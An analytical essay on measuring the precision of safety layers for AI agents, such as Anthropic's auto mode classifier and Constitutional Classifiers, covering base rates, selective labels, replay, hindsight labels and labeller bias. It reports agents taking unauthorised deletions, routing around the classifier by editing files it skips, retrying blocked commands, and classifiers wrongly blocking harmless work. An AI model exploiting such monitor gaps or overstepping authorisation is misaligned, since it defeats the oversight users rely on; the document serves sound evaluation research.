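Auto mode blocked 20 percent of the safe actions and 19 percent of the unsafe ones. Of the 49 actions it blocked, 27 were unsafe, a precision of 55 percent. Since 56 percent of all the actions were unsafe, blocking one in five at random would have done as well. With the error rates that Anthropic reported, precision at this prevalence would have been over 99 percent.

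The results for the separate tasks are more varied. The table gives rates calculated from the counts that Ji and colleagues report.

| Task | Actions | Prevalence | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 89 | 36 percent | 47 percent | 11 percent | 71 percent |
| Deleting stored files | 88 | 95 percent | 7 percent | 25 percent | 86 percent |
| Deleting branches | 32 | 69 percent | 23 percent | 20 percent | 71 percent |
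| Restarting services | 44 | 9 percent | 25 percent | 33 percent | 7 percent |
| All tasks | 253 | 56 percent | 19 percent | 20 percent | 55 percent |

The classifier did distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones on job cancellation. Precision was highest for deleting stored files, even though auto mode missed 93 percent of the unsafe actions there. Nearly everything the agent tried in that category was unsafe, so almost any block would be correct. Restarting services had higher recall than deleting stored files but the lowest precision, because only 4 of its 44 actions were unsafe. Some of these rates are based on very few actions. For example, the 25 percent false-positive rate for stored files is one block out of four safe actions.

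The paper's text gives a false-positive rate of 29.5 percent for restarting services, which is 13 mistaken blocks divided by all 44 actions. The rest of the paper divides by safe actions only. There were 40 of those in this task, so the comparable rate is 32.5 percent. The agent also retried blocked commands one at a time in this task, so some of the 13 blocks are probably repeats of the same mistake.

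Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between the 81 percent and Anthropic's 17 percent to a different workload, and reject the conclusion that Anthropic's figure is wrong. Their benchmark consists entirely of cases at the edge of what the user authorised, while Anthropic's 52 actions came up in ordinary work. Anthropic's review of its own misses points to the same weakness, however. In most of those it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A benchmark made of ambiguous instructions will produce more of these errors.

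Part of the gap between the two tests comes from which actions they count. In the benchmark, 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier by design. The files held the lists of jobs and stored objects, and when the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the list instead. All 51 unsafe edits count as misses. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it still missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones, so the exemption for edits explains only a small part of the gap. The figure that includes edits is the relevant one for users, since an unauthorised deletion does the same damage whichever tool the agent used.

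The tests also define a correct block differently. In the benchmark, saying that a stale job "could use attention" counts as authorising the agent to cancel it, so blocking the cancellation is a false positive. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. By that standard the block looks correct, so the benchmark's false-positive rate partly measures a disagreement over policy.

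The study used one agent model, simulated tools and one run per prompt, and it describes the classifier as it was in April 2026, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. It does show that both error rates depend on the environment as well as the classifier. Moving from the low-risk to the high-risk environment alone raised the false-positive rate from 9.2 to 34.8 percent and lowered the share of missed unsafe actions from 88.1 to 74.7 percent. Changing the traffic can therefore change all three quantities in the precision formula at once.

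### Counting every block on ordinary traffic as a mistake

Developers often skip labelling. They run the layer on ordinary traffic, assume that all of it is harmless and report the block rate as the false-positive rate. Anthropic has done this with its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop people from tricking its chat models into helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

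The first version refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this a substantial false-positive rate, which assumes that nearly all the refused traffic was harmless. That assumption is safe, because even if 1 conversation in 1,000 were a real attempt to get weapons information, excluding those would hardly change the 44 percent figure. An improved version had a rate of about 1.74 percent. Another version, covering only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000.

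Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a successor that flagged, in shadow mode, 0.05 percent of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They treat this figure as a false-positive measure too, and write that the system improves on the false-positive rate of earlier work.

The system flags 5 queries in 10,000, and at a rate this low, the assumption that every flag is a mistake matters much more. If one query in 10,000 is a real attempt and the classifier catches it, one of the five flags is correct. If five are real attempts and it catches them all, every flag is correct and the true false-positive rate is zero. As a layer flags less harmless traffic, a larger share of its remaining blocks may be correct, so it becomes less safe to treat them all as mistakes.

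The block rate can still serve as an upper bound on the false-positive rate. Call the block rate *b*. It is the sum of correct and mistaken blocks as a share of all traffic:

*b* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

This makes *b* a weighted average of recall and the false-positive rate, so *b* lies between them. If the layer blocks a larger share of harmful cases than of harmless ones, recall is the higher rate and the false-positive rate cannot exceed *b*. Nearly every useful layer meets this condition, but auto mode in the stress test did not. Its block rate was 19.4 percent, below its false-positive rate of 19.8 percent.

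The bound also requires counting all of the layer's blocks. The 0.38 percent from 2025 is the increase in refusals over the same model without classifiers. It leaves out harmless questions that the classifier would have blocked but the model already refused, so it isn't an upper bound on the classifier's own false-positive rate.

For the same reason, when Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05 percent with the earlier 0.38 percent, they are comparing a total with an increase. Their paper reports a production refusal rate of 0.073 percent for their own version of the older design, with a new threshold. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that, but appears almost nine-tenths lower when compared with 0.38 percent. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent, though they needed more compute and were somewhat easier to break.

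An upper bound from general traffic applies only to the average user. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Someone who asks mostly about chemistry could therefore be wrongly refused much more often than the average user, and an operator selling to chemists would need a sample of chemists' traffic.

If Anthropic used this shortcut for auto mode's 10,000 tool calls, the 0.4 percent would be the rate of all blocks, correct and mistaken, and precision would be *rp* / *b*. With a recall of 83 percent and 1 dangerous action in 1,000, about 8 of the 40 blocks would be correct, so precision would be 21 percent instead of 17. A precision of 96 percent would require about 46 dangerous actions among the 10,000, or 1 in 216, instead of 1 in 10. That is still a lot for ordinary office work. Which of these figures apply depends entirely on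 how Anthropic labelled the 40 blocks.

Some developers instead take blocks as evidence of harm prevented. At the payroll software company Gusto, about 10 percent of Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one denial by auto mode, which Anthropic calls "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But Gusto could see the same figure even if its agents never attempted anything dangerous. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, and mistakes occur independently, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one mistaken block.

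## What counts as a true positive when the blocked action never happened

To calculate precision, someone has to label each block as right or wrong, and reviewers can disagree about a block even when they agree on all the facts. They might call it a true positive because the action broke a written rule, went beyond what the user had authorised, was intended to cause harm, or would have caused harm. Whether it would have caused harm is the hardest to check, since the layer stopped the action before it had any effect.

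### Four definitions applied to one block

In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of changes to a software project). The agent listed the remote branches, which sit on a server that a whole team may share, and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Anthropic designed auto mode to block such a command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

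| The block is right if the action... | Evidence needed | Verdict on this block |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a written rule | The command and the rules in force | True positive if the rules cover deleting shared branches |
| Exceeded what the user authorised | The user's messages and a policy for reading vague ones | True positive on Anthropic's reading, false positive on a looser one |
| Was intended to harm | The agent's reasoning and whatever influenced it | False positive |
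| Would have caused harm | The contents of the branches and what would have happened next | Unknown |

Reviewers can apply written rules more consistently than the other definitions, but they still have to interpret them. Auto mode's default rules forbid irreversible destruction and changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create. Anthropic's summary doesn't mention branches, so a reviewer would have to decide whether the rules cover them. An action can also match a rule and be harmless, which is why Anthropic keeps a list of exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already declares. A developer can also raise rule-based precision by writing broader rules, since every blocked deletion is a true positive if the rules forbid all deletions.

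Whether an action was authorised depends on how the reviewer interprets the user's request. Anthropic instructs its classifier that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, but blocking the deletion would probably be a mistake by the looser standard of Ji and colleagues' benchmark if the branches really were old.

Whether a blocked action counts as a true positive also depends on whose permission it needed. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to reduce a cloud computing bill. Stopping one cluster of machines would be enough, but another team has reserved it for a customer demonstration, and its record states that nobody may stop it. A second version of the test differs only in that the record permits stopping the cluster. The same command is a violation only in the first version, so a reviewer who sees just the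 command can't label it.

Defining a true positive by intent suits layers that look for misuse by people, but it fits agents poorly. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, instructions an attacker has planted in something it reads, or a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly for overeagerness and honest mistakes, where nobody means any harm. An intent-based definition would therefore count most of the blocks Anthropic wants from the classifier as false positives.

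Whether the deletion would have caused harm depends on facts outside the log. The branches might have held a colleague's only copy of a month's work, or nothing that anyone wanted. In the original incident the deletion went ahead, and Anthropic could see afterwards that the agent had misinterpreted the instruction. If auto mode had blocked the deletion, the only evidence would be the command and the decision to block it.

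Reviewers working from a log can usually judge only whether a blocked action broke a rule or exceeded its authorisation. The claim that "96 percent of interventions were true positives" therefore most likely means that 96 percent of the blocked actions did so. Readers could easily mistake it for the much stronger claim that the layer prevented 96 harms for every 100 blocks.

### Why the outcome is missing

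Let *Y\** be 1 if an action would cause harm when it runs and 0 if it would not, and let *Z* be 1 if the action ran and 0 if the layer blocked it. In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the recorded outcome is

*Y* = *ZY\**

When an action is blocked, *Z* is 0, so *Y* is 0 whether or not the block was necessary. Harm-based precision is the average of *Y\** among blocked actions, but the operator never observes *Y\** for those actions.

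Researchers call this the selective labels problem and developed much of the theory by studying bail decisions. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, partly by predicting whether the defendant will return to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains that we find out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. Released defendants are not a random sample, because judges chose them for seeming safe. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) had the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compared an algorithm's bail decisions with judges' decisions. If the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, there is no record of what that person would have done.

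One workaround is to predict the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar files, but this fails if the judge noticed something the file leaves out, such as the defendant's behaviour in court. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such unrecorded information leads to misleading evaluations. Another common workaround is to use a proxy outcome. For a blocked command, an operator could check whether the user later ran it by hand, which would suggest the user wanted it. But users often approve commands by reflex, so this proxy would count some dangerous commands as harmless.

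D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the general point that evaluation data come from the same decision system that developers want to improve. An automatic safety layer differs in two ways from a judge deciding whether to release defendants. The layer uses only its input, so an operator who keeps that input has all the information behind the verdict. A layer with a fixed threshold also blocks everything that scores above it, whereas judges differ in strictness and release at least some defendants of most kinds. Standard statistical corrections assume that every kind of case has some chance of producing an observed outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely reasonable, because decision-makers always treat the clearest cases the same way. With a fixed threshold,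 the assumption fails for every blocked action.

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants the most lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. A model then picks the riskiest of them to jail until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. If the judges handle similar defendants, researchers can compare the model's results with the stricter judge's without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done if released.

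An operator could apply the same idea to a safety layer. Suppose the layer blocks actions that score above 0.80 for a random half of users and above 0.90 for the rest. Actions that score between 0.80 and 0.90 then run only for the second group. If 30 of 200 such actions cause harm, about 15 percent of the additional blocks at the stricter threshold are true positives under the harm-based definition. The experiment provides no information about actions that score above 0.90, because the layer blocks them for everyone.

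### Shadow mode and replay

In shadow mode every action runs, so the operator can see what happens after the ones the layer would have blocked. But all the harm that an active layer would have prevented also occurs. That may be acceptable for a new layer if an older one is still protecting users, although the operator then learns nothing about the actions that the older layer blocks. In the *Owner-Harm* trial, for example, someone could have checked the consequences of the calls that only the new layer flagged, instead of relying on the developer's review of a sample.

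Shadow mode makes a layer look worse than it is when harm is slow or hidden. If an agent leaks a password in June and a thief uses it in December, the operator will probably record the leak as harmless. The mix of cases also differs from live use because shadow mode blocks nothing, so the log lacks the retries that follow a block.

Replay avoids real damage because the operator restores an isolated copy of the system as it was just before the blocked action and lets the agent continue there. Fayyazi and colleagues did this with simulated tools. They took episodes (complete runs of an agent on one task) in which the agent had done something unauthorised, and cut the record of each just before that action. They then generated the agent's next turn twice with the same random seed, once with an intervention and once without, and followed both versions for 6 to 12 more turns.

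Even for a known violation, it can be uncertain whether an action "would have caused harm". In runs without an intervention that started from exactly the same history, Google's Gemma-4 repeated the unauthorised action in that turn in only 41 percent of cases, though 68 percent of runs contained a violation within six more turns. Meta's Muse Glimmer repeated it in that turn in 17.5 percent of cases. An operator therefore needs several replays with different seeds to estimate the probability that a blocked action would have led to a violation.

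To replay an action, the operator needs the agent's full context and a snapshot of everything the agent could access, which is far more than most logs contain. Operators that delete the text for privacy can't replay actions at all. Replay also works better for checking whether an action broke a rule or lacked authorisation than for checking whether it would have caused harm. A copy of the server can confirm that a command deletes twelve branches, but it can't show whether a colleague needed one of them.

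### Labelling with hindsight

Another option is to study runs where nothing intervened and use what happened next to judge whether an intervention would have helped. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, built a dataset of 6,923 decision points this way from public records of coding agents. For each decision, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 generally saw the task, the history, the agent's proposed action and the recorded continuation, then chose one of three labels: allow the action, send the agent back with corrective advice, or pause for a human. It was told to intervene only if doing so would make the agent more likely to complete the task, so the harm here is a failed task rather than damage to the user or anyone else.

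Human reviewers audited 2,252 of the proposed interventions and rejected 570, or 25.3 percent. Many of these involved a flawed action the agent could recover from, or a problem it had already noticed and was fixing. Others were requests for human help before the agent needed it. The reviewers overturned a label only when the record contained clear evidence against it, so the true share of unnecessary interventions could be higher.

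Zhao and colleagues focused the audit on proposed interventions because an unnecessary one can derail a run that would have succeeded. The 25.3 percent therefore measures how often GPT-5.5 proposed an intervention without good reason, not how often it chose "allow" when an intervention would have helped. A developer who used such labels to evaluate a layer would know something about errors in the positive labels but very little about those in the negative ones.

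Labeling in hindsight takes little extra work because the records already exist, but each record shows only one way events could have continued. A reckless command may turn out fine by luck, and a failure may follow a sensible command that didn't cause it. Zhao and colleagues call their labels "a hindsight-informed judgment rather than a measured difference between outcomes". When they later judged their finished monitor's interventions, they ignored what happened afterwards, because a lucky outcome could make bad advice look good.

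The method also fails on intervention log entries. Zhao and colleagues didn't use the rest of a run as evidence once the agent had stopped to ask a human a question, because the answer had changed the run's course. Every block changes the course too, since whatever follows is the agent's response to being blocked. An operator can use hindsight only on actions that ran, and then has to assume that the blocked ones were similar.

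### Releasing blocked actions at random

The most direct way to measure harm-based precision is to let through a small random sample of the actions the layer would otherwise block and record whether they cause harm. Because the sample is random, it is representative of all blocked actions. If the operator releases some kinds of action more often than others, it can correct for this by weighting each outcome by one divided by that action's probability of release.

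This measurement causes the most harm when the layer's blocks are usually correct. If 96 percent of blocks really do prevent harm, releasing 100 blocked actions will cause about 96 harmful outcomes. An operator might accept that when the harm is small, such as a ride-booking assistant answering a medical question its owner would rather it refused, or an agent deleting a file the operator can restore from a backup.

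Releasing a blocked case to see what happens is unacceptable when the potential harm is severe. The damage may be irreversible, and it can harm people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Releasing the case may not even reveal the outcome. If a chat model explains a step in making a biological weapon, the company that runs it is unlikely to find out what the user did with the answer.

Setting the release probability to zero for severe cases protects people, but no weighting can then recover those outcomes, because the weight would be one divided by zero. The operator has no good reason to assume that severe blocks are right as often as low-stakes ones, since a layer may be excellent at recognising off-topic questions and poor at distinguishing a weapons programme from a biology course. For severe harms, developers therefore have to judge blocks by whether the action broke a rule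 or exceeded permission, possibly with support from replays, and they should state that their percentage measures this.

### Correct verdicts and useful interventions

Even if a layer's verdict is correct, acting on it can make things worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small "critic" model to predict during a run whether an agent would fail its task. On tasks it had not seen in training, the critic had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen case that fails than to a randomly chosen one that succeeds. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

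The critic's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.963. If failure counts as the positive class, that score requires a precision of at least 93 percent, so this critic was about as precise as the layer in the 96 percent claim.

Vasudev and colleagues then let the critic intervene. When it estimated the chance of failure at above 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. They tested this on 100 questions that require combining facts from several documents. With the version that undid actions, the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64 to 38 percent, while that of another agent, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70 percent.

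Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps of runs where the agent already had the right answer. After a rollback, the agent often abandoned that answer and started an unnecessary search, which triggered further interventions. On a third agent, Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57 percent with no interventions, 51 percent with the critic's interventions, and 49 percent with random interventions at the same frequency. Most of the loss therefore came from interrupting the agent, regardless of how good the prediction was.

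Let *F* be the share of runs that fail without interventions, *c* the share of those that interventions rescue, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that interventions ruin. Then

change in success rate = *Fc* − (1 − *F*)*d*

Intervening helps only if *F* is greater than *d* / (*c* + *d*). Vasudev and colleagues estimate that a perfect critic, which intervened only in runs that would have failed, would have raised MiniMax's success rate by just 4 points. The actual interventions lowered it by 26 points, which means they rescued about 4 runs in 100 and ruined about 30. So *c* is about 11 percent and *d* about 47 percent, and intervening would help only if the agent failed more than about 81 percent of its tasks, but it failed 36 percent. On a set of simulated household tasks, where Qwen-3-8B failed more than 90 percent of the time, the best version of the intervention raised success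 by 2.8 points.

The 0.94 may also overstate how well the critic tells good runs from bad ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that when researchers pool runs from many tasks, a predictor can get a high AUROC by recognising which tasks are hard. Vasudev and colleagues pooled steps from 21 test tasks. Fayyazi and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only cases that share a task template.

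By contrast, the monitor that Zhao and colleagues trained on their hindsight labels had modest precision but raised the number of solved coding tasks from 15 to 22 out of 50. It intervened 242 times, and they judged 109 of the interventions beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. Its precision is 45 percent if only beneficial interventions count as correct, and 89 percent if neutral ones count too. The gain in solved tasks is fragile, because the number fell to 18 when Zhao and colleagues changed how the monitor stored intermediate computations, which altered 13 of 896 comparable verdicts.

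Both experiments measure task success, and a safety layer can be worthwhile even if it lowers that. Stopping an agent from deleting a colleague's work is useful whether or not the agent then finishes its task. But a safety layer can correctly block an action and still achieve nothing, for instance when the agent gets the same forbidden result another way.

### Interventions per prevented violation

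One measure is the number of interventions per violation prevented. It resembles the "number needed to treat" in medicine, the number of patients doctors must treat for one to benefit. The operator can count interventions in the log, but has to compare similar runs with and without the layer to find how many violations it prevented.

Fayyazi and colleagues report figures that allow a rough estimate of how many interventions it takes to prevent one violation. Their layer reads an agent's internal activations just before each action to estimate whether the action is unauthorised. When it flags an action, it makes the agent rewrite the turn while adjusting the activations to steer the agent away from the violation. For Muse Glimmer, the layer reduced the share of unauthorised-version episodes with a violation from 42 to 17 percent, and it fired about 3.8 times per episode. If both figures describe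 the same kind of episode, 100 episodes involve about 380 interventions and 25 prevented violations, or about 15 interventions per prevented violation.

Precision could be perfect in this example. If an agent tries four times to stop the forbidden cluster, all four interventions are correct, but together they prevent at most one violation. The ratio of correct interventions to prevented violations therefore rises with each repeated attempt.

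Like precision, the ratio depends on prevalence, because the layer also fired about once per episode when the action was authorised. If only 1 episode in 100 involved an unauthorised action, there would be 9,900 needless interventions for every 380 useful or repeated ones, and the ratio would be about 411 instead of 15.

The comparison has to cover the whole run, because an intervention may only delay a violation. On Gemma-4, a single intervention at the decisive moment reduced violations in that turn from 41 to 5.5 percent, but 70 percent of the violations it had seemingly prevented happened anyway over the next six turns. A log of that intervention would contain true positives that mostly just delayed a violation. Checking every action worked much better, and reduced violations over the longer period from 68 to 15 percent.

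In another version, the layer rewrote the agent's turn at the first flag and sent every later flag to a simulated approver, which applied the test's permission rule. In Gemma-4's unauthorised episodes, the approver blocked 29 of the 51 actions it received, so only 57 percent of these later flags were correct. Violations still fell from 70 to 9 percent, and in the authorised episodes the agent completed as much of its work as without the layer.

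## Who labels the interventions, and how that moves the true-positive rate

Even when everyone agrees on what a true positive is, precision depends on who labels the blocks. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, the 937 blocks have a precision of 100 percent by the test's design, but about 15 percent if the participants' decisions serve as labels. The labeller may be the developer who built the layer, a user, someone who handles appeals, a hired annotator or a language model. Each has different information and different reasons to judge a block right or wrong.

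### Developers

Developers know what each rule is for and can usually look up more context than anyone else. They also want the layer to work, and a good result may decide whether they can deploy it. A developer who knows why the layer blocked an action can easily find the evidence that supports the block and stop looking, which tends to raise the precision figure.

The *Owner-Harm* trial shows how much can depend on one developer's judgement. The new layer, called Nous, ran in shadow mode for just over 11 days. The 97.5 percent calculated earlier comes from counting 157 of its 161 extra flags as true positives. The paper's first author reviewed the flags knowing what Nous had decided in each case. *Owner-Harm* acknowledges this, warns of confirmation bias and says the results should be treated as observations about individual cases, not as a controlled study. The first author read only a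 stratified sample of the 157 (one drawn separately from different groups of calls), and the paper doesn't give the sample's size.

These cases left a lot of room for judgement. In most of the 157, an agent read some data and then sent something to an address outside the owner's trust boundary, which is the set of people and systems that the organisation running the agent allows it to deal with. The four mistakes were the same kind of call, but to a legitimate internal address. The label therefore depends on whether the address is inside the boundary, and a reviewer who knows that Nous flagged the call may label a doubtful address as outside. The figure would fall from 97.5 to 95.7 percent if three of the 157 labels were wrong, and to 87.6 percent if 16 were wrong.

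Nous and the older system gave the same verdict on 99.47 percent of the 30,204 calls. The 161 extra flags from Nous account for all the disagreements, so Nous apparently never allowed a call that the older system blocked. The author reviewed only those 161 calls, so the review could not find harmful calls that Nous had allowed.

One author tuned Nous and then labelled all 450 scenarios in the paper's own benchmark, without a second annotator. Nous detected 85.3 percent of the harmful scenarios in that benchmark, but blocked only 4 of 27 attacks (14.8 percent) on AgentDojo, which other researchers built and labelled. The gap could reflect the different labellers, the different attacks, or both. Nous detected every harmful scenario on AgentHarm, another outside benchmark, but its developers had derived many of its rules from patterns in that benchmark.

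Developers don't always judge their own systems generously. Snowflake's reviewers confirmed only 21 of 610 flagged sessions, and Wu reported precision as undefined where a less careful developer might have claimed 100 percent. But a published percentage doesn't show how strict the reviewers were, so readers need to know who the reviewers were and what information they had.

### Users

Users know what they asked for, which other reviewers often have to guess. They also produce labels without extra work whenever they approve or reject a permission prompt. But a user in the middle of a task wants to continue, and approving is usually the quickest way to do so.

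Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97 percent. Most of the commands were probably safe, so high approval rates don't prove that users were careless. However, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts. They may read plans more carefully, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

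The test in which auto mode blocked 89 percent of planted dangerous commands also measured how often people approve such commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work and showed each of them one planted command partway through. The command appeared only in the text of the prompt, so approving it did no damage. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were blocked by both, by each one alone and by neither.

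| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Every command in the table was dangerous, so all 937 of the classifier's blocks were correct. If the testers' decisions were used as the reference labels, only 137 of those blocks would count as true positives, and precision would be 14.6 percent.

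The same labels would overstate recall. The testers rejected 143 commands, and the classifier blocked 137 of them, which gives a recall of 96 percent instead of 89. The testers probably noticed the most obvious dangers, which the classifier seldom misses. An operator that builds a test set from actions its users rejected will therefore tend to overestimate recall, even though the same users' approvals make precision look far too low.

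Real users may do better or worse than these testers. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a real log contains many that are harder to judge. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts, so the study measures only one kind of labelling error. The company also used the result to support making auto mode the default. Still, the difference between 143 and 937 is large enough that these limitations are unlikely to reverse the finding for obvious dangers.

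The testers also became less careful during a session. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same. Reviewers could also become less careful when they work through a long queue in which nearly every case has the same answer.

Some approvals involve no decision. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Across all users, 62 percent had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If the log records these commands as approved, an operator may mistake a rule written months ago for a judgement about a specific command.

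Blocks are even harder for users to label, because auto mode sends its denials to the agent and users don't see most of them. Users who do hear about a block may also hear the classifier's reasons before they form an opinion. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, quotes a Gusto engineer on being stopped: "it made sense and explained why". This is useful feedback, but it comes from a customer whom the developer chose to interview, and he had already heard the classifier's reasons. He also switches out of auto mode for his most sensitive production work, so his experience doesn't cover the actions where a wrong verdict would matter most.

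### Appeals

Services that restrict accounts or remove posts often let people appeal. A successful appeal is fairly strong evidence of a false positive, because the operator has to admit its own mistake. Most people who are wrongly blocked may never appeal, though, so an intervention that wasn't overturned isn't necessarily correct.

Suppose a layer makes 10,000 blocks, users appeal 800 of them, and the operator overturns 400. The operator could then report that 96 percent of its blocks stood, although only 50 percent of the appealed blocks did. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,200 blocks, so neither figure measures the layer's precision. If the appeal decisions are right, precision could be anywhere from 4 percent (if every unappealed block was wrong) to 96 percent (if every one was right).

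The operator can estimate how many unappealed blocks were wrong by reviewing a random sample of them by the same standard. If 30 of 300 are wrong, about 920 of the 9,200 probably are. Adding the 400 overturned blocks gives about 1,320 mistakes, so precision is about 87 percent.

People have many reasons not to appeal. Someone whose harmless question was refused can rephrase it or use another service faster than they can fill in a form. Others don't know that they can appeal, don't speak the language of the form, or don't expect anyone to read it. Some would have to explain something private, such as a medical condition, to show that their request was harmless. People who did break the rules sometimes appeal too, since they risk little by trying, so appealed cases include correct interventions as well as mistaken ones.

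Making it harder to appeal also improves the figure. If the operator in the example moves the appeal button to a page that few users visit, and appeals fall by half, it will probably overturn about 200 blocks instead of 400. The share of blocks that stand then rises from 96 to 98 percent, although the layer makes as many mistakes as before.

The staff who decide appeals usually know that the layer blocked the case, and they may hesitate to overrule it. They may also have more information than the original log contains, because the user can explain what they were doing. The explanation can correct a mistake, but a dishonest user can invent an innocent purpose.

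Appeals are little use for coding agents, because an agent that is denied tries something else, and a scheduled job that stops at 3 a.m. may have nobody watching it. Appeals also provide almost no evidence of missed harm, because people rarely appeal when the layer lets them do what they wanted.

### Hired annotators

Hired annotators aren't defending a product or trying to finish a task, so they have less reason to favour one verdict. But they also know less about each case. They have to judge from whatever material the operator supplies, and may not know whether a branch was in use or whether an email address belonged to a business partner.

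Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, measured how much careful annotators disagree about agents. Their test has 1,072 scenarios in which a simulated user pressures an agent to overstep its authority. In one, an agent has to review the records for a building permit. A summary states that every inspection passed, but the source records show that the fire inspection is still pending. One agent checked the records, reported no discrepancy and moved the permit to final closeout.

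OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether each run was safe. To check its judgements, Jia and colleagues gave 160 complete runs to two pairs of students with a background in AI. The students in each pair labelled the same runs independently. They saw the task, the type of risk, a short statement of what the agent was allowed to do, the full interaction and the tool outputs, but not GPT-5.4's label.

| Comparison | Same label | Share |
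|---|---|---|
| The two annotators of a run | 128 of 160 runs | 80.0 percent |
| An individual annotator and GPT-5.4 | 250 of 320 labels | 78.1 percent |
| GPT-5.4 and the annotators, where both annotators agreed | 109 of 128 runs | 85.2 percent |

All three labels matched on 109 of the 160 runs, or 68 percent. Each annotator received written guidelines and spent two hours on the task. If the pairs shared the runs equally, each annotator had about a minute and a half per run, so more time might have settled some of the disagreements. Others may come from ambiguity about what the agent was allowed to do.

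If reviewers disagreed as often about the blocks in an intervention log, the operator's reported precision could depend on the rule for combining their labels. Suppose two reviewers label 100 blocks and disagree on 20. Precision is 20 points higher if a block counts as correct when either reviewer thinks it was than if both must agree. The operator could report 96 percent under the first rule and 76 percent under the second.

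Random mistakes by reviewers also tend to lower a high precision figure, because when most blocks are correct, reviewers have more chances to reject a correct block than to accept a mistaken one. Suppose two reviewers are equally accurate on every kind of case and make their mistakes independently. To agree 80 percent of the time, each must judge about 89 percent of cases correctly. Each would then confirm only about 89 of 100 blocks even if all 100 were correct. If reviewers like this confirmed 96 percent, the blocks were probably much easier to judge than these test runs, or the reviewers knew the layer's verdicts and were swayed by them.

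High agreement is not always reassuring either. Two reviewers who never read the cases, and each mark a random 96 percent of blocks as right, would agree on about 92 percent of them. Cohen's kappa is a common measure that adjusts for this. If *a* is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

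kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reviewers who never read the cases would have a kappa of about 0 despite agreeing 92 percent of the time. If the annotators of the 160 runs each called about half of them unsafe, their kappa would be about 0.6, even though they agreed on only 80 percent.

Another check by Jia and colleagues shows the problem in real data. Two annotators rated the quality of 160 generated scenarios, and a scenario passed if an annotator gave it at least 3 out of 5 for correct risk label, realism and tool design. Of the 320 judgements, 307 (95.9 percent) were passes, and the annotators agreed on 147 scenarios (91.9 percent). But there were 13 failing judgements and 13 disagreements, so whenever one annotator failed a scenario, the other passed it, and kappa is no higher than zero.

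Both annotators passed most of the scenarios, but the review provides little evidence about which ones were bad. A developer who reports that two reviewers agreed on 92 percent of blocks should therefore also report how many blocks both rejected.

### Language models

Developers increasingly use language models as labellers because people can't read all the traffic. Models are cheap and don't get tired, but their labels depend heavily on the information they receive.

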